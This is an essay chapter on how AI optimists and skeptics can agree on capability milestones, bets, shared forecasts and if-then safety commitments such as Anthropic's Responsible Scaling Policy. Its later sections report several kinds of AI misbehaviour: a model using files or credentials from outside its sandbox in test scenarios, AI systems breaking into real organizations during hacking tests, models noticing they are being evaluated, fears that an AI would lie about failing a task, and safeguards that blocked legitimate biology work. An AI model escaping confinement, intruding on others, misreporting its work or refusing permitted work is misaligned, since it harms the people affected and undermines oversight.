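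## Agreeing on capability milestones in advance

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky described a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within the next two years.

By his account, there was a silence before two panelists answered, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. They named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and high scores on Winograd schemas, which are puzzle sentences that take common sense to interpret. At the time, AI got 50 to 60 percent of these right, and one panelist felt quite confident that it would not reach 80 or 90 percent in two years. Within months, a new system had reached about 70 percent.

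Yudkowsky concluded that most confident talk about distant AGI is not based on any worked-out model of progress. He argued that anyone who knows what AI will be unable to do in ten years should have some easier two-year predictions ready. He is the only source for the story, and he names neither the conference nor the people who answered, so nobody can check what the silence meant.

Even if it happened as he says, the panelists may simply have been thinking. Finding the least impressive impossible feat requires searching a huge range of tasks, and few people have done that before someone asks. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was also present, and might have set his company to work on anything they named. The panelists risked embarrassment if they were wrong and had little to gain from being right. A person can also have a view about decades without having one about the next two years,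 as climate scientists can forecast warming but not next month's weather. A skeptic who thinks AGI needs an undiscovered idea can expect many impressive products before anyone finds it.

The question is still a good one if people get it in writing and have a week to think. Those who expect AGI soon should answer its counterpart by naming the most impressive thing they are very confident AI will do within two years.

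### Writing a milestone that both sides can use

A prediction about "a robot that puts away the dishes" is too vague to use, because a robot might manage it once in a laboratory, with plates it has practiced on, while an engineer stands by. The two sides have to write down the task, the conditions, the date and the name of a judge. They should also record how likely each thinks success is, and what each will conclude from success or failure. People usually omit these conclusions, although they matter most if the aim is to change minds.

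Wording can change a forecast by decades. In a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave this an even chance within 44 years. Others were asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast gave that an even chance within 121 years. The second group had first forecast several individual occupations, which may have pushed their last answer later. Two people who argue about "human-level AI" without writing down what they mean by it could easily have a similar gap between their definitions and never notice.

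Suppose Dana, who gave unsupervised AI a 5 percent chance within twenty years, says, "AI can't really plan." Omar, another invented character, gives it 60 percent. He could mention chess programs, but she would reply that this isn't what she means. So he asks what real planning involves. She says it means working out the steps from a loose goal, keeping within limits such as a budget, and changing the plan when something goes wrong. They look for a task that needs all of this and agree on the following:

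> By December 31, 2027, a single publicly sold AI system will organize ten two-day training events for a company, each for 40 people, and at least eight will succeed. An event succeeds if everyone has a place and a suitable meal, the trainers and equipment arrive on time, and the cost stays within the budget. The company writes a one-page brief for each event after the system's release and keeps it private. Two weeks before each event, the company withdraws one trainer, whom the system must replace. The company's staff may sign contracts and approve payments but may not suggest or correct anything. The system gets one attempt at each event. A professional event organizer, named by both sides, decides which events succeeded, and a named substitute takes over if she can't. If nobody has run all ten events by the deadline, the milestone is void.

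Because the briefs are private and new, developers can't train a system on them. The missing trainer tests whether the system can change its plan, and requiring eight successes in ten makes a lucky pass unlikely. Without the last sentence, Dana could win just because nobody ran the trial. Before they sign, she and Omar should also check that an experienced person can meet the same standard.

They then fill in their forecasts. A again means that, within twenty years, AI can do most skilled work without supervision. Both think this would bring a 20 percent chance of catastrophic loss of control.

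| | Dana | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI passes | 20% | 75% |
| Probability of A now | 5% | 60% |
| Probability of A if AI passes | 15% | 68% |
| Probability of A if AI fails | 2.5% | 36% |
| Risk of catastrophe through A now | 1% | 12% |
| Risk if AI passes | 3% | 13.6% |
| Risk if AI fails | 0.5% | 7.2% |

Each person's two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to the present one, as Alice's did. For Dana, 0.20 × 15 + 0.80 × 2.5 = 5. If AI passes, she will still be far more skeptical than Omar, but her estimate of the risk will have tripled, and the value she places on the safety tests will have risen from up to $100 billion to up to $300 billion. Omar can't fairly demand a bigger change, because she told him beforehand how much a pass would raise her estimate.

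The same milestone would have little effect on the view of Victor, who puts A at 0.01 percent. If he also gave AI a 20 percent chance of passing, a pass could raise his estimate to 0.05 percent at most.

Betting odds give some information about the bettors' probabilities. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two allies staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if real output per person grows by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. At these odds, MacAskill's side of the bet is attractive to anyone who puts the chance above 20 percent, and the other side to anyone who puts it below, but the bet doesn't show how far above or below they are. It also tests AI's effect on the economy, which a company can't easily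 produce by training a model for the test.

### Five pictures and a three-year bet

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried the image generator DALL-E 2 and found that it mixed up his instructions. When he wanted an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a description specifies. Alexander expected a few months of ordinary progress to fix most of these problems. A commenter known as Vitor called this naive. He thought DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked an internal model of the world, and suspected that truly solving the problem would be as hard as building general intelligence.

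They bet $100. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* gives the terms. On June 1, 2025, they would give five prompts to the best image generator they could access and generate ten pictures for each. The prompts included the fox, a raven with a key in its mouth, and a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

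Allowing ten attempts per prompt makes the test much easier than "correct in every particular" suggests. Suppose each picture a model makes has an independent 10 percent chance of being right. For each prompt, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The chance of succeeding on three or more prompts is then about 77 percent, so a model that got nine pictures in ten wrong would probably have passed. Soon after agreeing to the bet, Vitor wrote in a comment on an article about it that taking only the best picture made the task too easy, but that he would not try to pull out.

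The scores depended on the judge as well as the model.

| Date | Model | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | 5 of 5 |

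Alexander announced in September 2022 that he had won. He had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots because Google's model wouldn't generate images of people, and he made allowances for a robot that didn't look much like a farmer. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI output, had his staff judge the pictures. They accepted only the cat in a top hat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the basketball, which was supposed to be red, was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

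On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), the community forecast reached 90 percent, but the question resolved as No. Forecasters had underestimated how hard the remaining prompts would be, or how strict Chen would be. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen still expected the bet to be won by 2025, though he asked how well it measured image understanding. Even late in the bet, people scored the same model differently. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* credited Imagen 3 with four of the five prompts, while Alexander credited it with three.

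In July 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reported the final result, with Gwern's agreement. In that post, Alexander wrote that he and Vitor had agreed to let robots stand in for people, but Vitor replied in the comments that they never had. Vitor also described waking up in 2022 to hundreds of comments that treated the bet as over, though nobody had asked him. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* reports that Vitor conceded. In it, Alexander apologizes for changing the terms slightly and for announcing victory, withdrawing the claim and announcing it again without consulting Vitor. The terms of a bet should therefore also specify who may declare it won, and require that person to contact the other side before publishing anything.

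Vitor wrote that he had been too pessimistic about progress in AI capabilities, "but not by a lot", and that he would have won a two-year bet. He still thought that following several instructions at once was one of the main difficulties for current methods, and gave the example of a model that added a small feature to a program and lost half the program. The bet was not about catastrophe, so the result gave him no particular reason to change his view of the risk.

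### Bryan Caplan's exams

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his fall 2022 labor economics midterm, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan reasoned that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and compared enthusiasm for AI to mass hysteria. He had won all 24 of his previous bets when Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, offered him another. Under the terms Barnett summarizes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he wins if an AI gets an A− or better on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029.

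Three months later, GPT-4 took the labor economics exam and scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan's Bet On It post *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, subtitled "When the answers change, I change my mind," describes his surprise and "no small dismay". He first suspected that his earlier post had entered the model's training data, but knowledgeable friends told him it hadn't.

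Caplan (2023) tested this reasonable suspicion in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* by giving the model his latest undergraduate exam, which it almost certainly had not seen. It scored 74 out of 90, where about 50 was enough for an A.

Two exams do not satisfy the terms of the bet, which runs until 2029, but Caplan has already revised his opinion of what AI can do. His is the clearest case of a skeptic changing his mind about capability because of a test he had chosen. But an economics exam gave him no obvious reason to change his mind about whether AI might kill everyone, and Barnett had not asked him beforehand whether a good result would do so.

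Barnett has also been on the losing side of a forecast, when he and Tamay Besiroglu bet against people who expected fast AI progress. On the prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them wrote that his timelines had been "simply too long" and that he had chosen the milestones carelessly, because past trends implied that the pair would lose unless progress slowed a lot. Anyone can avoid this mistake by extending the current trend to the deadline before signing a bet. If the trend passes the milestone, the skeptic is betting on a slowdown, which makes sense only if he expects one.

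### Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. It covers ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Three of the tasks are writing books that could win a Pulitzer, writing screenplays that could win an Oscar, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Even if AI can do the other seven, Brundage needs it to do at least one of these three to win.

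The deadline has not arrived, so no one can yet examine the loser's views, but we can already consider what each result should mean. If Marcus wins because AI still writes mediocre screenplays, that will be weak evidence about danger, since a system could write poor drama and still be excellent at hacking. If Brundage wins, AI will have completed most of the tasks, including at least one that requires prize-worthy work, and a skeptic who thought this impossible should greatly raise his estimate of its abilities. Whether he should also worry more depends on how he connects those abilities to harm, and agreeing to a list of ten tasks doesn't commit him to a view on that. Brundage and Marcus could commit to one now if each wrote down how his estimate of some specific harm would change after eight successes, and after seven.

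"Pulitzer-caliber" also leaves much to the judges. Prize committees disagree about books by people, and a judge who knows that a machine wrote a book may hold it to a different standard. Judges could reduce this problem by reading AI and human work without knowing which is which.

### Longer records

A few bets can't show which side forecasts better, because people choose their opponents and their tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 accuracy check partly avoids this problem, since everyone in its 2022 tournament answered a shared set of questions. On AI, both superforecasters and domain experts expected too little progress. Superforecasters gave about a 2 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave about 9 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

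This counts against the superforecasters' judgment of how fast AI would improve. It doesn't show that they were wrong to put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent, because someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve at mathematics and still be right about whether it will try to seize power.

Opinions about timelines also depend on who decides that AGI has arrived. For a report of June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely most of the panel was to agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median answer was 80 percent. Assuming that this happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that was hard to automate could delay the date by years. Someone who expects "AGI by 2030" under an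 easier definition may therefore disagree with this panel less than it seems.

Forecasters who warn of risk have also graded their own predictions. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and soon far exceeds human ability. In February 2026 the project compared events with the scenario and concluded that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. One critic objected that this average relied heavily on test scores and data-center construction. A more important quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research, had by the project's own estimate advanced at only 17 percent of the predicted pace.

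Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who work on the project, replied that the 17 percent came mostly from a correction to the starting point. Suppose a forecaster believes that some quantity is at 10 and predicts it will reach 20 in a year. A year later it is at 11.7, but she has learned that it started at 2. Compared with her original estimate of 10, it rose by only 1.7, which is 17 percent of the increase she predicted. But it actually rose by 9.7, so her prediction of the pace was nearly right and her error was mostly in the starting level.

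Both errors matter, because a lower starting level means AI reaches any given ability later. Nobody can observe the speedup of research directly either, so the forecasters were comparing one of their own estimates with another. Revenue is easier to check, and Kokotajlo said that by spring 2026 the leading companies' revenue had moved ahead of the scenario. The self-assessment was useful mainly because the project had published figures specific enough for a critic to use against it.

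### Why a passed milestone may change nobody's mind

Both sides can agree that AI met a milestone and still disagree about what that shows. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won his bet, but accused him of defending a modest claim, that AI would manage five particular prompts, and then celebrating a much larger one, that it had mastered compositionality. Marcus asked the same model to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He also suspected that prompts discussed in public for three years had ended up in the training data.

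Alexander answered that the model did equally well on new prompts of about the same difficulty, which is good evidence against memorization. He had also reported in his victory post that it failed on a more complicated prompt of his own. So the two largely agreed that the model could reliably combine a few elements but made mistakes with many. They disagreed about whether the mistakes were a matter of degree that further progress would fix or a sign that something was missing, which could not be settled from the five prompts.

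Each should also have weighed his own earlier statements. In 2022, Marcus wrote in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* that when he said AI had hit a wall, he mainly meant compositionality. In 2025 he acknowledged that the new model was markedly better than DALL-E 2. That improvement should count as some evidence against a wall, even if much remained unsolved. Alexander had claimed in *Open Thread 242* only "some evidence" that ordinary progress was enough, and had conceded that Marcus was sensible about how little five examples could establish. By 2025 he was saying the bet was about whether AI would "master" the skill.

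A skeptic may also see no connection between a milestone and risk. Dana's milestone worked because she had stated how a pass would change her estimate of A, and she already had an estimate of the danger if A came true. Vitor and Caplan had stated neither. A campaigner who wins a bet about pictures and then says "so you should be worried" is drawing a conclusion that the bet didn't cover.

Some milestones can't show which side is right because both sides expect them. The critic of *AI 2027* pointed out that people who foresee an explosion of AI progress and people who foresee gradual change make much the same predictions until AI becomes extremely capable, so steady progress until then would fit both views. Lifland expected some evidence before then to favor one side, but thought it would have to be interpreted carefully.

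Finally, after AI passes the test, the skeptic may say that the task was never a good measure of intelligence and name a harder one. To an observer, this looks like moving the goalposts, and sometimes it is.

### When changing the test is fair

Skeptics have a serious reason for discounting a passed milestone, and Yudkowsky himself has explained it. Because people are unsure how much intelligence different tasks require, the impressive tasks that computers manage first will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Some people once thought a machine would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. But when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, its methods were so specific to chess that people learned mainly about chess from its win. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's mastery of Go more seriously because the program used more general methods.

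A skeptic can therefore reasonably ask how a system passed, but he can't give the same answer every time. By Alice's arithmetic, if an AI's success at a task wouldn't change his estimate, he can't cite its failure at that task as evidence of its limits.

Someone who finds a flaw in a test after seeing the result can revise the test without moving the goalposts. He should first concede the result under the terms he agreed to. He should then name the flaw and ask himself whether he would have raised it if the result had gone his way, as in the exercise that Lord, Lepper and Preston gave their participants. Last, he should write down a replacement test, with a date, a judge and the conclusion he will draw, before anyone knows how AI will do on it. If he skips any of these steps, other people have good reason to think he is protecting his opinion.

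Vitor did well by this standard. He conceded, and he had described the flaw in the test years earlier, when he risked losing the bet because of it and mentioning it could only make him look like a sore loser. But he did not offer a precise replacement. Caplan followed almost the whole procedure within weeks. He reported the first A, named a possible flaw, found an exam without it and published the second A.

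Alexander was on the side that expected progress, but his 2022 claim to have won the bet fails because he changed the humans in the prompts to robots after the bet had started, then used that change to excuse the robot farmer. Had Vitor made the prompts harder, Alexander would surely have objected. People who warn of catastrophe should be held to their original terms too. Someone who moves a predicted disaster from 2027 to 2030 should first record that he was wrong about 2027, and say what he will conclude if 2030 also passes without a disaster.

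Marcus conceded the old result. He had objected since 2022 to drawing large conclusions from particular prompts, so his complaint was not an afterthought. He also offered Alexander a new prediction that at the end of 2027 it will still be easy to find failures of compositionality that a teenager would notice. The prediction has a date, but no definition of "easy" and no judge. He and Alexander could fix this by choosing someone to write 50 new scene descriptions in December 2027, testing the best public model once on each, and asking a few teenagers to count the mistakes. They would still have to agree on how many failures would mean Marcus was right.

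## Conditional statements and commitments that both sides can accept

Two people who agree on a milestone commit to drawing stated conclusions from a test. They can also agree on a conditional statement, even if one expects the "if" part to come true soon and the other expects it never will. A company or government can go further and make an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated precaution if AI reaches a stated capability.

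### What two opposed teams agreed on

In April 2025, two accounts of AI's future appeared within two weeks of each other, and both reached far more readers than their authors expected. One was *AI 2027*, the scenario whose authors later graded their own predictions. The other, *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

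That July, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher who took part, drafted a statement of their shared views, and the others revised it until they were satisfied. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

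The first two claims are that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI will not be one if someone develops and deploys it within the next decade.

The essay defines strong AGI as something like "humans in the cloud": AI systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate with one another at least as well as the best people. They can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply.

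Anyone who accepts this definition has nearly accepted the second claim. The two teams expect AI to stay normal for a while because people whose tasks it takes over can move to other tasks, and because automating one part of a process leaves other parts that slow the process down. Strong AGI would remove both limits by definition, since it would also be better than people at moving to new tasks.

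The words "and deployed" matter too. Narayanan and Kapoor think organizations will take a long time to put AI to use, and that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory without learning from the real world, which also takes time. The "if" part assumes that developers have overcome both obstacles within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore agree that their view would have failed in that scenario and still keep all their reasons for thinking it won't happen.

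Their admission has some value because it specifies what would prove them wrong. But it is useless as a warning, because once strong AGI is at work throughout the economy, it will be obvious that things are no longer normal. The pair also offers little on the period just before. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* team says AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, especially if it matches the best people in most jobs well before it does so in nearly all of them. One reader asked about a world in which AI does 60 to 70 percent of the tasks in AI research while people still supply the ideas. That is not strong AGI by the essay's definition, so AI should still be normal, with research speeding up but "not dramatically so".

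The essay gives no number for "dramatically", and people may soon need one. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evaluation group METR estimated in autumn 2026 that AI had made AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Without a number, both sides could quote the essay in support of their reading of that estimate, whether as an ordinary gain from a good tool or as the start of an explosion.

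"Not normal" also doesn't mean "catastrophic". Dana and Omar, the invented pair who agreed on a milestone, both put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if AI could do most skilled work unsupervised. The two teams gave no shared estimate of the chance of catastrophe from strong AGI.

### Shared policies and remaining disputes

The teams agree that developers of the most advanced AI should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should examine systems during and after training, and governments should hire people who understand the technology. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside safety researchers. They think nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agree that a rapid,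 secret jump in AI's abilities would be dangerous, so governments should watch for one.

The essay also records where they still differ.

| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| What do high test scores show? | Some tests are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | Scores say little about real work, and people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
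| When will AI stop making simple blunders? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
| What if AI automates AI research? | Abilities will grow explosively | A lack of real-world data and other outside limits may hold progress back |
| Can people control strong AGI without solving alignment? | Other controls will probably fail as AI becomes more superhuman | Other controls will help people manage it |

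These disputes are about P(A) and P(H given A), which determine how much an expensive precaution is worth. But the shared policies are useful whichever side is right. For example, an auditor who never finds a dangerous superintelligence may still find a product that leaks customers' data. The essay doesn't propose a pause, a licence for training large models or a limit on computing power, all of which would cost a lot if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. The pair of conditional statements helped the two teams describe their disagreement, but their agreement on policy doesn't depend on those statements.

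Narayanan and Kapoor had explained earlier, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, why they didn't expect a middle ground. They think the two accounts rest on different ideas of how technology affects society, so combining parts of each may produce contradictory views. If they are wrong, they wrote, they are probably wrong "wholesale". In conversations they described, the *AI 2027* side asked what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045 and saw the lack of an answer as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor thought nobody could usefully describe a world that far ahead. They considered common ground on policy more important than agreement on beliefs.

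The joint essay fits this argument because it identifies a condition under which one of the two views, slow change or fast change, would have failed, and lists actions that make sense under both. It does not compromise by predicting moderately fast change.

It is a weaker model for conversations with other skeptics. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the label "AI skeptics", and they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities continue to advance rapidly. They found it strange that readers warmed to their essay after GPT-5 disappointed people, because their argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. Someone who thinks chatbots are a fad would dispute much of what Narayanan and Kapoor accept, including the claim that AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

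### The shared forecasts a year later

Both teams expected AI to do very well on tests and still fail at ordinary errands. They thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat human experts on every test of ability in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. These tests include Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and SWE-bench, which asks AI to repair real software. They thought this could be true even of ARC-AGI-3.

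That last suggestion looked bold in March 2026, when every leading model scored close to zero on the test. By September, AI had "saturated" it with one of ARC Prize's two harnesses but not the other.

In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, choosing ones that models often failed. It reported that at least 59.4 percent of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. Models may therefore lose points because of mistakes in the test, or gain them by remembering solutions. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that scores are a poor guide to real work, but it also means that the remaining failures aren't proof of AI's limits.

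The benchmark forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong as written. Its heading describes saturation as likely, but the detailed version says only that it is "possible" by 2027 or 2028, which would still be true if saturation didn't happen. Asking each author for a probability would make the forecast more informative.

None of the authors would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't send the customer to London by accident. They also fear that AI would sometimes fail to book anything and then lie about it.

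Results from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, show that a model can be both capable and unreliable. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which experts used the model for biology projects. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model. But Anthropic also reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and overrating the novelty of small variations.

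Anthropic also tested whether the model would stay inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it used files or credentials from outside in 3.1 percent of more than 1,800 scenarios, or more than 50 times, down from 39 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose, and most of the tasks were impossible without escaping, so the rate in normal use should be lower. The improvement is large, but the remaining rate is far too high for work in which a single lapse could be disastrous. Neither trial involved booking flights, but both fit the authors' view that AI can be very useful when a person checks its work, even before anyone could trust it to work alone.

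Another shared forecast, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, may have been too cautious. Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, has already solved two open problems in theoretical physics. One was a calculation about black holes in very small model universes that physicists had given up on in 2003 because it was too laborious. By Anthropic's account, the model finished it largely on its own. Completing a calculation that people had already set up is a narrower feat than deciding what to investigate, so the forecast may still hold on a strict reading. But opponents can agree on a forecast and both be wrong, so shared forecasts still need to be checked.

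### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If an AI model has capability X, the developer must have precautions Y in place, and must delay releasing or even developing the model until they are. By the time the paper appeared, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed policies of this kind, and 16 companies had said they would adopt something similar.

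His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent, and that the person might have a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

Because of this danger, a developer may release such a model only if even determined users reliably fail to get this advice from it. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run a copy. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't release or even store the model.

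Testing for the capability is harder. The ideal experiment would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can do that safely. Researchers could instead give the novices laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. Most developers use written questions that are much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on those is probably not a capable adviser, but a good score means only that the developer can't rule the danger out.

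Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that precautions begin when tests suggest the capability is near. A model may also do better for a skilled tester than a careless one, or do well only because its training included similar questions. He thinks testers will probably never be able to rule out the capability completely.

### What a skeptic pays by agreeing

Karnofsky calls such a commitment "an appealing compromise" because people who expect the capability soon can expect important precautions soon, while people who expect it late or never can expect to do little more than run tests. On this view, a skeptic who thinks the trigger will never be met loses almost nothing by agreeing.

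His description of the tests shows what is wrong with this. The skeptic pays for the precautions if the capability arrives, but also if it doesn't and the tests can't rule it out. His expected cost is

C = T + (*p* + *f*) × M

where T is the cost of testing, M the cost of the precautions, *p* the chance that the capability arrives, and *f* the chance that it is absent but the tests can't rule it out.

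Suppose Victor runs an AI company and gives the weapons capability a 0.01 percent chance. Testing costs $20 million and the precautions would cost $500 million. If the tests never raised false alarms, he would expect to pay $20.05 million. If there is a 30 percent chance that the tests are inconclusive, and the commitment requires precautions in that case, he should expect to pay about $170 million, even though he still thinks the danger is imaginary. He may still prefer the commitment to a law that requires the precautions from everyone, which would cost him $500 million. But he should check whether the commitment requires precautions "if tests show the capability" or "unless tests rule it out".

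The precautions also make models less useful to customers. Fable blocks high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research tasks, and passes them to an older Claude model. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new version's safeguards equally robust. If they are, more than half of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary for that level of protection, and some presumably stopped honest biologists from doing their jobs. Precautions could hurt a company that gives away its model's weights even more, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a copy. Karnofsky accepts that open release has large benefits and does not decide whether a tripwire should forbid it.

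Even "running tests" can do harm. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases from 2026 in which AI systems broke into real organizations during tests of their hacking skills. Google's Gemini got into three companies. Meta's Muse reached another after a testing firm mistakenly left it connected to the internet, and Anthropic found three break-ins by Claude when it reviewed 141,000 test runs. These accidents are evidence that the capability is real, which weakens the skeptic's position. They also show that T can include damage to people who never agreed to take part.

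Laws can also do harm by addressing the wrong problems. A review in Jotwell summarizes *AI as Normal Technology* as holding that new laws against the catastrophic harms of AGI would be premature and would solve the wrong problems. Karnofsky partly concedes the point, warning that many of today's tests and precautions could look ill-conceived after another year or two of experience.

A skeptic should also check how narrow the trigger is before signing an if-then commitment. A model could become an expert adviser on weapons, or an expert hacker, while still failing at most office jobs. If the trigger is one of those skills, the skeptic could have to do what he promised even if he is right to doubt that AI will ever do most skilled work.

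People who fear AI also make concessions when they agree to wait for a trigger. They accept that developers need not take these precautions before then, and they rely on tests that may miss a dangerous ability. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes it harder to predict their behavior in real use. Karnofsky acknowledges that the framework probably can't be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

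The compromise therefore resembles a bet that each side expects to win. If the trigger condition is close to being met, anyone who agreed only because they never expected that to happen has a reason to renegotiate.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic called its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first edition, in 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

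Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. In effect, Anthropic had added a second condition to the "if" part, which depended on what competitors had released.

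TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) gives the company's reasons for scaling back its safety policy. Models had approached the thresholds, but no one could establish whether they had crossed them. In biology, the available tests could neither demonstrate a high risk nor rule one out. This inconclusive result, the same one that cost Victor $150 million, made it hard to use the thresholds to build public agreement. The US government had also become less interested in regulation. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, argued that if one company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

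Karnofsky foresaw this difficulty. In 2024 he suggested that early commitments could contain an "escape clause" for a company whose less careful rivals were catching up, and hoped that this situation was not imminent. Seventeen months later, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he defended Anthropic's change. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if others did not make similar ones. But he admitted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

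In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz replies that people had relied on the promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly. Both men can be right, because people may depend on a promise even when it warns that it may change. A skeptic and a campaigner who agree on a commitment should therefore also agree on who may change it, how much notice is required, and whether a change can take effect after a model has come close to the trigger.

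The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, includes new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop novel weapons. A revised threshold may be clearer or stricter than the old one, but anyone who accepted the old wording has to decide again whether to accept the new wording, much as Vitor would have had to if Alexander had openly rewritten his prompts.

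The new policy relies more on published plans, regular risk reports and outside reviewers. Mowshowitz considers it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, but companies sometimes carry out their plans. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal system that finds ways around the company's biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as the outsiders paid to look for them. Anthropic set a target date of January 1, 2027, and says it finished in October 2026, though it judged its own success.

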